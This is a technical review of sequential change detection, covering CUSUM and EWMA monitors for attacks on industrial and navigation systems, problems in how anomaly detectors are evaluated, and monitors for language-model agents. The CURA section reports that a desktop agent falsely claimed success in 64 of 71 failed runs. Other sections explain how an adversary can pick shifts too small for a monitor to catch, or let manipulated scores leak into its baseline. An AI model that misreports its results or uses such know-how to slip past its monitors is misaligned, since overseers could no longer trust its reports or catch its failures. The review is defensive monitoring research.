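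The bound available for CUSUM and its window-limited version is looser than the one for the FMA test. It requires a limit equivalent to 4.4 standard deviations over the same six seconds, and the guaranteed maximum miss probability rises to 1.3%. If the standard permits at most 1%, only the FMA test can be used. Much of this difference comes from the bounds, but the FMA test also missed fewer changes in simulations with a million runs.

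In a second example, the disturbance increases the variance of a tracking error. The smallest change that would cause an unacceptable position error multiplies the variance by 25, and the guaranteed miss probability for it is 1.7%. The change that actually occurs multiplies the variance by 49, which lowers that probability to 0.27%. A defender who doesn't know the size of the actual change in advance has to assume the worst case and use 1.7%, so the monitor is unavailable.

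Egea-Roca and colleagues tested only reflections, so their results are indirect evidence about spoofing. An attacker who sends false signals may not produce the normally distributed disturbance that these calculations assume.

### Wrong settings in a water network

A simulated attack on a water network is closer to deliberate manipulation. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Sequential Test for Detecting Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Do, Fillatre and Nikiforov, 2015) models a network with two reservoirs, a tank, two pumps and four pressure sensors. An intruder steals water from a reservoir, switches off a pump and falsifies the readings of two sensors for a short period.

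The monitor uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the next sensor readings from a model of the network. In normal operation, the prediction errors are independent and average zero. During an attack of the kind the defender expects, their means follow a pattern that the defender can calculate from the model. The FMA test weights the errors from the last eight steps by this pattern, giving the most weight to those that the attack should disturb most.

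At the same false-alarm probability, the FMA test had a lower worst-case probability of missing an attack than ordinary CUSUM, a window-limited CUSUM with one fixed limit, and a test based only on the size of the current errors. Do and colleagues then varied the attack and the noise without changing the test's settings.

- **Duration.** The test assumed an attack of eight steps, and the true duration ranged from 5 to 11. Shorter attacks caused more misses. Longer ones made no difference, because an alarm after the eighth step counted as a miss anyway.
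- **Strength.** Attacks up to 10% weaker than assumed caused more misses, and stronger ones caused fewer.
- **Noise.** More noise than assumed increased both misses and false alarms.

In the running example, with a window of 8, a limit of 3 and a shift of 2, the FMA test misses at most 0.4% of manipulations that last eight steps and at most 30% of those that last five. If the noise variance is 20% higher than assumed, the chance of a false alarm at each step rises from 0.13% to 0.31%.

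These tests favour the defender because the attack always roughly followed the expected pattern. A different attack may disturb errors that the test gives little weight, and the calculated miss probability then no longer applies. A less specific test is somewhat less sensitive to the expected attack but depends less on predicting it correctly.

### Results from a water-treatment testbed

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a testbed for security research with a public dataset of attacks. In *Detection of Hidden Data Manipulations Using Statistical Steganalysis for Decision Support*, Sokolov, Chepurna and colleagues (2026) used 36 of the dataset's 41 documented attacks, leaving out five with no visible effect on the recorded values. They classed 12 as stealthy, meaning the attack lasted at least ten minutes and the readings always stayed within three standard deviations of a rolling mean.

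The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected. CUSUM and EWMA charts together scored 74.6% on all attacks and 61.2% on the stealthy ones. The best neural network scored 93.0% and 78.6%. Combining the charts with features of how each sensor rounds its readings gave the highest score on the stealthy attacks, 84.3%. The rounding features help because false readings may not reproduce the usual rounding pattern.

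The charts' modest scores are probably due more to correlation between readings and changes in normal operation than to the attacks' short duration. The sensors report once a second, so a ten-minute attack affects 600 readings. If the readings were independent, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would move the average over those 600 readings by 4.9 standard errors.

The study reports no detection delays, so it is unclear how many alarms came while an attack was still in progress. It compares methods across five folds of the data and reports p-values below 0.001, but a signed-rank test on five pairs can't give a p-value below 0.031. The rolling mean supposedly covers 30 days, although the standard SWaT recording lasts about eleven. The charts' low scores on stealthy attacks are plausible, but the exact differences between methods deserve little weight.

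### Manipulated learning systems

Industrial control and navigation have physical models that predict normal readings well. Learning systems usually lack such models, so results from those fields may not carry over. *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria* (Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, 2025) studies a somewhat closer case, in which a service repeatedly recommends actions to several users, as a map server does when it suggests routes. In normal operation, no user gains by ignoring the recommendations. At some step, an opponent begins to manipulate them to harm one user, who sees only their own results.

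Kazari and colleagues treat deliberate manipulation as a game between an opponent and a user, and derive a generalised CUSUM rule that is asymptotically optimal against the opponent's best strategies. In simulations on a standard road network (Sioux Falls), the rule effectively limited the user's losses. But the manipulation continues until the user detects it, so the results don't show how often the rule would miss a short manipulation.

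These rules might also detect false ratings. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) cites work on detecting attacks in reputation systems, where participants rate one another. Suppose users normally rate 10% of a chatbot's answers as bad, and a coordinated group raises this to 30% for a time. A single rating has a baseline standard deviation of 0.3, so the shift is 0.67 standard deviations. With a limit of 3, even a moving average whose window exactly matches the burst reaches the limit on average only if the burst covers about 20 ratings or more.

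Training in rounds gives the monitor fewer scores. If someone corrupts the data for five rounds and the monitor gets one score per round, the scores must shift by at least 1.3 standard deviations for a matched average to reach the same limit. A defender could detect smaller shifts by collecting several scores per round. These calculations assume independent scores. A model trained on corrupted data may also keep behaving differently after the manipulation ends.

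### More sensors instead of more steps

Averaging over several sensors at the same step reduces noise without adding delay. Vasantam, Towsley and Veeravalli (2022), in *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of Transient Adversarial Attacks*, calculate how many sensors a defender needs against an opponent with limited resources. The change is permanent, but the opponent can temporarily make it look smaller. The detector sums all sensor readings and applies a plain threshold to the total.

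A defender who knows the limit on the opponent's resources can calculate the highest miss probability the opponent could cause within that limit, then add sensors until that probability is acceptable. In one example with a deadline of 15 steps, 25 sensors brought the highest miss probability below 5%.

This example allows a 10% chance of a false alarm at every step. Even with no change, a false alarm would occur within 15 steps 79% of the time, so the apparent miss probability starts at only 21%. A practical monitor needs far fewer false alarms, which requires more sensors. For the same shift of 0.1 in each sensor, with no concealment, the formula gives 14 sensors at a 10% false-alarm chance per step and about 475 at 0.1%.

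The sensors must also be independent. If the noise in every pair of sensors has a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of sensors can't reduce the noise more than ten independent ones would. Monitors that read the same language model output may well be more strongly correlated than this.

An opponent may also control some of the sensors. *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (2016) evaluates rules under the worst behaviour of a known number of corrupt sensors. With three sensors, one of them corrupt, the best of the rules compared declares a change when a second sensor raises an alarm, so at least one alarm is honest. With more honest sensors this rule can be very inefficient, because to first order it detects a change no faster when more of them are affected.

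### The smallest shift a monitor can guarantee to detect

The first-order formula for the shortest possible delay, log ARL divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, assumes that the shift stays fixed as the ARL grows. But an opponent who knows the ARL can choose a smaller shift when the ARL is larger. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) studies this case.

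They prove that the delay depends on the ARL multiplied by the divergence. If this product grows without limit, the shortest worst-case delay is about

log(ARL × divergence) / divergence.

If the product settles at a constant, the detection delay is a fixed fraction of the ARL, the average time to a false alarm. Making false alarms rarer then delays true alarms in proportion.

For normal scores and an ARL of 10,000, the full formula gives delays of about 370 steps for a shift of 0.14, 1,700 for 0.045 and 4,700 for 0.014. The first-order formula gives about 94,000 steps for the smallest shift, which is impossible because a false alarm would normally come much sooner. All these figures assume a CUSUM designed for the exact shift that occurs.

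A guarantee therefore has to specify the smallest shift it covers, and the sensible choice is the smallest that could do serious harm in the time available. Ramtin and colleagues also consider the total damage before detection. If the damage per step is proportional to the shift, their result implies that the greatest total damage from small shifts grows with the square root of the ARL. Making false alarms 100 times rarer would allow about ten times as much damage. This is a reason to add a second monitor with a shorter ARL, whose alarms lead only to a check that takes little effort.

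### Baselines that absorb a manipulation

These guarantees apply to shifts measured from a baseline that the opponent has not affected. If a monitor keeps re-estimating its baseline from recent scores, manipulated scores enter the estimate. Suppose a fifth of the scores in the new sample are shifted by 2. The estimated mean rises by 0.4, and the estimated standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.28 because the sample mixes two levels. A limit of 3 estimated standard deviations above the estimated mean is then 4.2 on the original scale, and a later shift of 2 measures 1.25 estimated standard deviations. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 would take about twice as long to detect it.

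Using the median instead of the mean helps somewhat. In this example the median rises by 0.29 and could not rise by more than 0.32, however extreme the manipulated scores were. The median gives less protection if the manipulation covers more of the sample.

When a baseline gradually gives older scores less weight, the damage depends on how long the manipulation lasts relative to the baseline's half-life, the time it takes a score's weight to halve. Sokolov, Chepurna and colleagues used a half-life of seven days for SWaT. With that half-life, the baseline absorbs 0.07% of a shift that lasts ten minutes, 9% of one that lasts a day and half of one that lasts a week. After the manipulation ends, the baseline stays too high for some time, which makes new upward shifts harder to detect.

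The baseline's seven-day half-life was chosen after trying values from 1 to 30 days. With half-lives of one to three days, more than 12% of normal periods caused false alarms as operation changed between weekdays and weekends. Half-lives of 14 to 30 days weakened the response to fast attacks. One possible reason is that a longer history contains more kinds of normal operation, which would increase the estimated spread. Absorption of the attack into the baseline can't explain the weaker response, because a slower baseline absorbs less.

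Data that arrives after a frozen reference is recorded cannot change it. Some detectors in the review *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) are defined with such a reference. One compares the latest window of errors with stored errors from attack-free operation. The defender has to be sure that the recording was free of attacks, since any manipulation in it permanently becomes part of the baseline.

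The main drawback of a frozen reference is that harmless drift causes false alarms, and a planned update to the system can make the reference obsolete immediately. Sokolov, Chepurna and colleagues recommend collecting at least seven days of data for a new baseline in process industries. During that time, the operator must either tolerate extra false alarms or rely on other checks.

One system combines a slowly adapting baseline with resets that only an operator can order. Its designers suggest logging who ordered each reset, when, and how the baseline changed. An operator can also compare every new baseline with the original, since several small changes can add up to a large one. With 10,000 independent scores in each baseline sample, a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between the means is about 3.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison can't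 distinguish manipulation from harmless drift, so someone still has to find the cause before accepting the new baseline.

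## What have tests on machine learning systems shown about smoothing?

Because smoothing makes neighbouring scores correlated, a test that changes the smoothing but keeps the same alarm limit also changes the false-alarm rate.

### Returns in multi-agent reinforcement learning

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, monitored two agents that learn a joint task by trial and error. One agent sees the colour of the goal and sends a message, and the other reads the message and moves. The score is the return, the total reward from one 25-step episode. Halfway through 40,000 episodes, either the landmarks changed colour or the reward moved to a different landmark. Each kind of change had three training runs.

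The detector, KSWIN, compares the last 10 values with a sample of slightly older ones. It finds the cutoff at which the share of values below the cutoff differs most between the two samples. With the settings used here, it signals a change only if this difference exceeds 0.92 out of a possible 1, so the two samples must hardly overlap.

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva gave KSWIN raw returns, a moving average of eight returns, and their own signal, Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR). PPR squares each change in the moving average from one episode to the next, then smooths the squares with an EWMA that gives the newest value weight β. In the table, early alarms are those before the change, and repeated alarms are all later alarms except the first. The last column is the 20,000 episodes before the change divided by the number of early alarms.

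| Change | Signal | Mean delay (episodes) | Early alarms | Repeated alarms | Episodes per early alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Raw returns | 18,424 (1 of 3 runs) | 0 | 0 | – |
| Reward | Moving average, w = 8 | 104 | 298 | 286 | 67 |
| Reward | PPR, w = 8, β = 2/3 | 251 | 10.7 | 11.0 | 1,900 |
| Colours | Raw returns | 4,178 (1 of 3 runs) | 0.3 | 0 | 60,000 |
| Colours | Moving average, w = 8 | 52 | 300 | 296 | 67 |
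| Colours | PPR, w = 8, β = 2/3 | 262 | 8.3 | 10.3 | 2,400 |
| Colours | PPR, w = 5, β = 2/3 | 674 | 21.3 | 24.7 | 940 |
| Colours | PPR, w = 10, β = 2/3 | 1,100 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 2,400 |
| Colours | PPR, w = 8, β = 1/2 | 142 | 44.3 | 43.0 | 450 |
| Colours | PPR, w = 8, β = 1 | no detection | 0 | 0 | – |

The moving average seems to be the fastest, with delays of 52 and 104 episodes. But it raised an alarm about every 67 episodes before anything had changed, so we would expect similar delays even without a change. The delays are therefore no evidence that it detected the changes.

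PPR probably did respond to them. If its alarms came at random at the rates in the last column, the mean delay over three runs would be as short as 251 or 262 episodes less than 1% of the time. The reward runs are better evidence than the colour runs, because Saberi Khomami and Vassileva chose the final settings by comparing options on the colour runs. Some early alarms may also reflect real changes, since the agents were still learning.

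There were about as many repeated alarms as early ones, over periods of about equal length, so most of the repeated alarms are probably ordinary false alarms rather than further signals of the change.

The results do not show which window is best. The middle window had the shortest mean delay, but random alarms could also have produced the mean delays at w = 5 and w = 10, and the three delays at w = 10 had a standard deviation of 697 episodes.

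The false-alarm counts are easier to explain. Successive eight-return averages share seven returns, so subtracting one average from the other leaves an eighth of the difference between the newest return and the one eight episodes earlier. PPR therefore undoes most of the smoothing and mainly measures how much the returns vary. A lasting shift in the mean return affects this difference for only eight episodes.

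If the returns are independent, the correlation between neighbouring values is 7/8 for the moving average and, for PPR, 1/2, 1/3 and 0 when β is 1/2, 2/3 and 1. Early alarms on the colour runs fall in the same order, from 300 for the moving average to 44, 8 and 0 for PPR. KSWIN's limit assumes independent values, but correlation makes ten neighbouring values more like each other than like older ones. Much of the difference between the signals may therefore come from using one limit for all of them.

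### Quality scores in long conversations

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, calibrated the limits using smoothed scores. Three language models each had 30 conversations of 100 turns, in which they kept track of something that changed, such as warehouse stock. A solver calculated the correct answer at every turn. Question difficulty stayed constant in 12 of the 30 conversations and changed at scheduled turns in the other 18.

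The monitor tracked accuracy and five other measures of quality. Three of them can be computed without knowing the correct answer: consistency, which is how often repeated replies give the same answer; coherence, which falls when neighbouring steps in a reply's reasoning contradict each other; and stability, which is how similar the reasoning is across repeated replies. At each turn, the monitor averaged a measure over the last 10, 20 or 30 turns and passed the average to a detector as if it were a single score. The main analysis used 20 turns.

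The five detectors were CUSUM, EWMA, ADWIN, the Page–Hinkley test and the drift detection method (DDM). The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, adds up deviations from the running mean. DDM raises an alarm when an error rate climbs well above its lowest level so far. Şenol set each detector to the most sensitive limit that caused alarms in at most 5% of the stationary conversations.

An alarm within 33 turns of a scheduled change counted as a detection. To count as an early warning, a signal also had to raise its alarm before the accuracy monitor did in the same conversation and stay within the false-alarm limit, and it had to do so across models. No signal met all these requirements.

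One reason is that there was no healthy period. When the models saw the full conversation history, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions never got harder. For accuracy, most configurations had no limit that met the 5% target. The other measures detected at most 11% of the changes within 33 turns.

Some of these measures also carried little information about the failure. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed, its coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47, and its stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model can reason consistently from a wrong stock figure, and changing the smoothing window does not correct for that.

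Şenol then replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state, which prevented the collapse and left only the scheduled changes. CUSUM on the 20-turn average of accuracy detected 6 of 18 changes for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. A threshold rule on coherence raised alarms in 11 of the 18 changed conversations for Llama and 16 for Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 of the 12 stationary conversations for Llama and 3 for Gemma.

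The window caused some of the misses. A 20-turn average has no value until turn 20, and the monitor ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first scheduled change came at turn 34. In a later check, Şenol ran CUSUM on the unsmoothed scores, using turns 1 to 30 as the baseline. With accuracy scores, it detected 14 of 18 changes for Llama and 15 of 18 for Gemma. This suggests that the smoothing and the waiting period hurt detection, although the new limit also caused false alarms in 3 of Llama's 12 stationary conversations. With coherence scores, CUSUM still detected only 5 and 8 of the 18 changes, usually later than with accuracy scores.

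ADWIN never raised an alarm in the original analysis because the code left the variance term out of the limit. Corrected runs did not change the conclusions.

Even with a good baseline, one conversation contains little evidence. If accuracy is p₀ before a change and p₁ after it, a limit on the average of n independent answers has at least an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% false-alarm chance at a single check, only if

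p₀ − p₁ ≥ (1.64√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁)))/√n.

With p₀ at 80% and 20 answers, the smallest detectable drop is 24 percentage points. Keeping the total false-alarm chance at 5% over 67 checks raises it to 38 points, which is larger than any of the scheduled drops in accuracy (10 to 30 points). In simulations of the actual detectors, the drop had to be about 50 points to be detected from a single conversation. Pooling six conversations at each turn reduced this to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10. Results were similar for other window lengths, so adding scores per turn helped far more than changing the window.

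Current models may not fail in the same way. Şenol could not use the stronger Gemma 4 31B because even the benchmark's hardest questions were too easy for it.

### Varying λ and w in an agent monitor

The monitor in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) standardises about 15 measures of agent behaviour over a window of w steps and combines them into five scores. It raises an alarm when a score is far from its own EWMA, or when the five scores together are unusual by Mahalanobis distance. Shukla varied the EWMA's smoothing parameter λ from 0.15 to 0.35 and w from 40 to 120, and reports that performance stayed stable, but gives no figures for the different settings.

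The EWMA here is a moving baseline, so λ controls how fast the monitor adapts to a change, not how much it smooths the scores. If a score rises steadily, its distance from the baseline settles at (1 − λ)/λ times the rise per step, which is 5.7 times for λ = 0.15 and 1.9 times for λ = 0.35. λ should therefore strongly affect this part of the monitor when drift is gradual. It apparently didn't, and without figures readers can't check why.

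Shukla generated the event streams artificially, inserted four kinds of fault, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. The paper also describes 8,400 logged events from a real assistant, but gives no separate results for them.

The reported gains in speed contradict each other. Compared with fixed thresholds, the monitor cut the mean detection time from 12.3 to 5.6 seconds for goal drift and from 11.7 to 4.2 seconds for safety violations. These are reductions of 6.7 and 7.5 seconds, but the paper gives the range across all fault types as 2.3 to 3.9 seconds. It also reports a reduction of 1.6 to 3.3 seconds compared with an EWMA alone, but its figures for goal drift imply 4.2 seconds. At least some of these numbers must be wrong, so the claim of stability deserves little weight.

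### Smoothed prediction errors in telemetry

Numenta, a software company, was smoothing prediction errors before these studies, because it had found that a threshold on raw errors caused many false alarms. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics* (2016) describes its method. The monitor fits a normal distribution to the errors in a long window and raises an alarm if the average error in a short, recent window lies far enough into the upper tail. In *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2015), which introduced Numenta's own benchmark, the company's detector had the best overall score. In one example, it raised its alarm three hours before two competing detectors.

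Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding*, compared this rule with their own on data from the Curiosity rover and the SMAP satellite. A neural network predicted each telemetry channel one step ahead. Abrupt but normal changes often caused spikes in the prediction error, so the researchers smoothed the errors with an EWMA.

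Their limit lies between 2.5 and 10 standard deviations above the mean of the recent smoothed errors. They choose the value for which removing all errors above it most reduces the mean and standard deviation, with a penalty for removing many errors or many separate stretches of errors. A pruning step then discards peaks unless a drop of at least 13% separates them from lower peaks.

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of the 105 labelled anomalies that a rule detects. Numenta's rule used a long window of 2,100 minutes and a short window of 10 minutes. It raises an alarm when the tail probability falls below ε.

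| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| EWMA-smoothed errors, no pruning | 48.9% | 84.8% |
| EWMA-smoothed errors, pruning | 87.5% | 80.0% |
| Short and long windows, ε = 0.01 | 75.8% | 71.4% |
| Short and long windows, ε = 0.0001 | 87.5% | 66.7% |
| Short and long windows, ε = 0.01, pruning | 91.7% | 62.9% |

At 87.5% precision, the new rule detected 84 anomalies and Numenta's detected 70. Both rules smooth the errors, so the comparison tests the thresholds and pruning and doesn't show whether smoothing helped. An alarm counted as correct if it overlapped any part of a labelled anomaly, however late.

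Hundman and colleagues call their reported precision too optimistic because they tested only about five days of data around each known anomaly and left out channels without anomalies. In a pilot on more than 700 SMAP channels, false alarms remained a major obstacle.

Later work raised broader doubts about such comparisons. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) found that an untrained model performed about as well as existing methods. The *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (2024) calls evaluation the field's main challenge, and uses data from three missions and new performance measures.

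Some newer detectors also smooth their scores. *RATFM* (2025) averages them over one estimated period of the data, because errors tend to be high at every regular peak. Each average then includes one such peak, so the peaks no longer stand out. *LEAP* (2026) tests smoothing separately from the rest of the detector. On 20 series used for tuning, a longer smoothing window raised accuracy, measured by VUS-PR, from 0.41 to 0.51. VUS-PR summarises precision and recall over many thresholds and several timing tolerances. It doesn't measure delay, so the gain isn't evidence that alarms came earlier.

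Smoothing can also add a delay that accuracy measures don't show. With the setting recommended in *COGNOS* (2025), a time step's score isn't final until every overlapping window that contains the step has contributed to it. A shorter wait makes the calculation less stable. Centred smoothing also adds a delay because it needs future scores.

### Point adjustment

Many time-series studies use point adjustment, which treats every step of an anomalous segment as detected if the detector flags at least one. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains the rationale, which is that one alarm is enough for an operator to examine the whole segment. But the adjustment can greatly raise a low score, as in an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) where F1 rises from 0.32 to 0.85.

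Point adjustment can give even random guessing a high F1 score. Suppose a recording of 10,000 steps contains five anomalies of 100 steps each, and a detector flags 2% of all steps at random. It flags about 10 of the 500 anomalous steps and 190 of the 9,500 normal ones, for an F1 score of 0.03. But it has an 87% chance of flagging at least one step in any given anomaly, so after point adjustment about 434 anomalous steps count as detected, and the F1 score rises to 0.77. If the 500 anomalous steps form a single segment, flagging 1% of steps at random gives an adjusted score of about 0.91.

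It is reasonable to count one alarm as enough for one anomaly, but that alarm then counts as up to 100 correct steps, while a false alarm counts as one wrong step. If each anomaly counted only once, the random detector would have about four detections and 190 false alarms, a precision of about 2%.

Kim and colleagues showed that random scores can match the best published methods after point adjustment. They proposed a stricter version, PA%K, which credits a detector with a whole anomalous segment only if it flags at least K% of that segment. In Lyu's synthetic tests (*Did We Actually Fix It?*, 2026), PA%K reduced the F1 score of random guessing from 0.90 to 0.28 with K = 20 and to 0.18 with K = 50.

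PA%K is a poor measure for alarm rules. A CUSUM that restarts after each alarm may flag only one step of a 100-step anomaly and get no credit for the segment, even if the alarm was prompt. A heavily smoothed score may cross the limit late but stay above it long enough for the segment to count as detected. Another variant in *Navigating the Metric Maze* credits the segment only if the detector flags one of its first k steps, which amounts to setting a deadline for detection. With k = 10, the random detector's F1 score falls to about 0.23.

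### Tuning, missing cases and unequal false alarms

Researchers often choose the alarm threshold after seeing the correct labels. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series across Heterogeneous Domains* (2025), which also tries several EWMA smoothing factors, reports the F1 score at the threshold that works best on the test data. Lyu calls it standard practice to report the best F1 score over a range of thresholds. Such a score shows how well a detector could separate the two classes, but an operator would not know the best threshold in advance.

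Choosing the smoothing on the test runs has a similar effect. Suppose five window settings have the same true mean delay, and the delay varies between runs with a standard deviation of 200 episodes. If each setting is tested on three runs, its mean delay has a standard error of about 115 episodes, so the lowest of the five means will be about 134 episodes below the true mean on average, by chance.

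Lyu measured how much this kind of selection helps random scores. On 250 series, a single random attempt rarely came within 10% of the best of six real detectors. When Lyu kept the best of 41 attempts, random scores came that close on 98% of the series by affiliation F1, a widely used measure, but on only 8% by VUS-PR. Measures based on precision and recall were generally much harder to inflate this way.

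Leaving out missed changes or other cases can also make detection times look better than they are. For the colour change, the reported delay for raw returns was 4,178 episodes, based on the only run with an alarm. Counting each of the two missed runs as the full 20,000 episodes after the change raises the mean to about 14,700. In *Anomaly Detection in Bunch Oscillations for Early Warning of Sudden Beam Loss* (2026), the average warning time before a particle beam fails excludes events whose first alarm counts as false. The study reports these false alarms separately, and the average means little without that count.

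Test results can also leave out late alarms. After an anomaly ends, a window still contains some anomalous data, so *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series across Heterogeneous Domains* ignores the steps until the window no longer contains any. This avoids penalising a detector for using a window, but an alarm that first comes during those steps counts neither as a false alarm nor as a late detection, so the results don't show all the drawbacks of a long window.

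A fair comparison of delays also needs equal false-alarm rates, which is why Lucas and Saccucci's use of the same ARL of 500 for their EWMA charts is useful. Giving each method the same nominal rate may not be enough. In *High-Dimensional Online Change Point Detection with Adaptive Thresholding and Interpretability*, Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) set a limit that values from a fitted distribution should exceed with a chosen probability, but they warn that overlapping windows and other approximations can change the actual rate. Researchers therefore need to measure each method's false-alarm rate on healthy data that they didn't use to set the limits, and adjust the limits until the rates match.

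## Do these methods give early warning on language-model agents?

Each agent task produces a new stream of scores, which often ends within a few dozen steps. That leaves little time to learn what is normal for that run, so the baseline has to come from earlier runs, and the limit on false alarms applies to whole runs.

If the agent goes wrong near the end of a run, few scores reflect the change. Suppose a run lasts 20 steps and a rule may raise a false alarm on at most 5% of healthy runs, with that risk spread evenly over the steps. By the limit on detecting temporary changes, the rule has at most a 24% chance of detecting a shift of 1 that affects only the last three steps, and at most an 84% chance if the shift affects the last nine.

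De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, distinguish an alarm that comes before a failure begins from one that comes while it is under way. Only the first leaves time to prevent the failure entirely. Most studies of agents measure the time from the alarm to the end of the run, which doesn't show whether the failure had already begun when the alarm came.

### CURA

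In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) monitored an agent that operates a desktop computer by reading screenshots, clicking and typing. They ran the agent, built on the language model qwen3.7-plus, once on each of 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. It fully solved 290 and failed 71. It claimed success at the end of 64 of the failed runs and never declared failure, so its own reports were of little use as an alarm.

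CURA computes six signals at each step, without access to the model's internals:

- **Phrases of difficulty:** the share of the last ten steps whose reasoning contains phrases such as "not working" or "different approach", from a list fixed in advance.
- **Unusual execution:** how improbable the step's duration, screen change, output length and reasoning length are, compared with successful steps of the same type.
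- **Visual surprise:** how far the next screen is from a forecast fitted to successful runs.
- **Output tokens:** how much text the model produced at this step (a token is a word or part of a word).
- **Spread of screens:** the entropy of the agent's visits to different screens, which is low when it keeps returning to a few of them.
- **Screen novelty:** an EWMA of how different each screen is from earlier ones, with λ = 0.3. Less novelty counts as more risk.

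The monitor standardises each of the six signals by its mean and standard deviation in successful runs, reverses the sign where needed so that higher means riskier, and adds the six together. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 accumulates the total.

The sum of six independent standardised signals has a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.4, so k is only a fifth of a standard deviation, and CURA is tuned to fairly small, lasting shifts. The signals also overlap, since output length enters two of them, and two are already smoothed over several steps. A textbook limit would be wrong for such a sum, so Kumar and colleagues set the limit by Learn then Test, using successful runs held out from the fitting. This accounts for the correlation, and the alarm needs no examples of failure.

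| Permitted false-alarm rate | CUSUM limit | Successful runs with an alarm | Failures detected | Median steps from alarm to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.7 | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 5.5 | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

At the 10% setting, CURA detected 30 of the 71 failures and raised false alarms in 19 of the 290 successful runs. These counts include runs used for calibration. In 200 random splits with separate test runs, it detected on average 41% of failures and raised false alarms in 5.6% of successful runs. The false-alarm rate exceeded 10% in 4.5% of the splits, about as often as the method allows.

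The median warning of 31 steps covers only the detected failures, which were unusually long runs. Half of all failures lasted 23 steps or fewer, too short for a 31-step warning. The median also falls from 42 to 19 steps as the limit is lowered, even though a lower limit can never delay an alarm in any given run. The drop must come from the newly detected failures, whose alarms come closer to the end. A long median warning can therefore be a sign that a monitor misses short failures.

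CURA worked best when the agent struggled for a long time. It detected 17 of 28 failures on tasks involving several applications, but only 2 of 9 in the web browser and none of the 5 in the word processor and media player. The missed runs typically ended quickly, with little repetition and a confident false claim of success. In one document-editing task, the agent carried out a mistaken plan without error and showed no unusual behaviour.

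### Run length and task difficulty

Failed runs averaged 2.4 times the length of successful ones, so a monitor that only measures length already does well. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The total number of output tokens had an AUROC of 0.802. Kumar and colleagues' best combination of eight whole-run signals reached 0.828, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

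They also compared live alarms. One alternative runs a CUSUM on output tokens alone, and the other raises an alarm when a run reaches a certain step. The table shows the percentage of failures each alarm detected, with all limits calibrated the same way.

| Permitted false-alarm rate | CURA, separate test runs | CURA, calibration runs included | Token CUSUM | Step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 28 | 27 | 18 |
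| 10% | 41 | 42 | 34 | 34 |
| 20% | 56 | 61 | 38 | 47 |

The figures for the two simple alarms include the calibration runs, so the second CURA column is the one comparable to them. At 10%, CURA detected more failures, 30 against 24, but the study reports no significance test for the difference. An alarm raised at step 40, regardless of what the agent is doing, catches a third of all failures. CURA's advantage is more convincing at 20%, where it detected 43 failures, compared with 33 for the step count and 27 for the token CUSUM.

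A variant of CURA replaced the CUSUM with a betting e-process computed from conformal p-values. It raised false alarms in 9.7% of successful runs, within the 10% limit. Its alarms came earlier than the CUSUM version's, but in fewer of the failed runs.

A monitor can also do well by recognising hard tasks. The agent checks whether the task is feasible before it acts, and measurements of that check alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.69. Adding plan information raised this to 0.74, and adding the first 15 steps raised it to 0.81. Much of the risk was visible before there was any change to detect.

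*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) compares repeated runs of the same task to separate the task's difficulty from the failure of a particular run. It reports that the predictors it tested were generally weak at telling successful runs from failing ones early in a run. They did better later in the run and with weaker agents. With a fixed token budget, deciding how many tokens to allocate to each task worked better than aborting runs after an alarm. In one analysis, aborting became worthwhile only once the AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Kumar and colleagues ran each task once, so their results can't show whether CURA would reach that range.

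Their own experiments also suggest that stopping the agent at an alarm is a poor response. With the limit tuned for 10% false alarms, stopping saved 28% of the output tokens but reduced the share of solved tasks from 80% to 72%. Calling in a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to correct the agent worked better. With the limit tuned for 20% false alarms, this recovered 23 of 70 failures, while 8 of the 46 successful runs with false alarms failed when rerun, so the number of solved tasks rose from 290 to 305. The experiment did not test having the stronger model step in at random moments, so it is unclear how much the timing of the alarms contributed.

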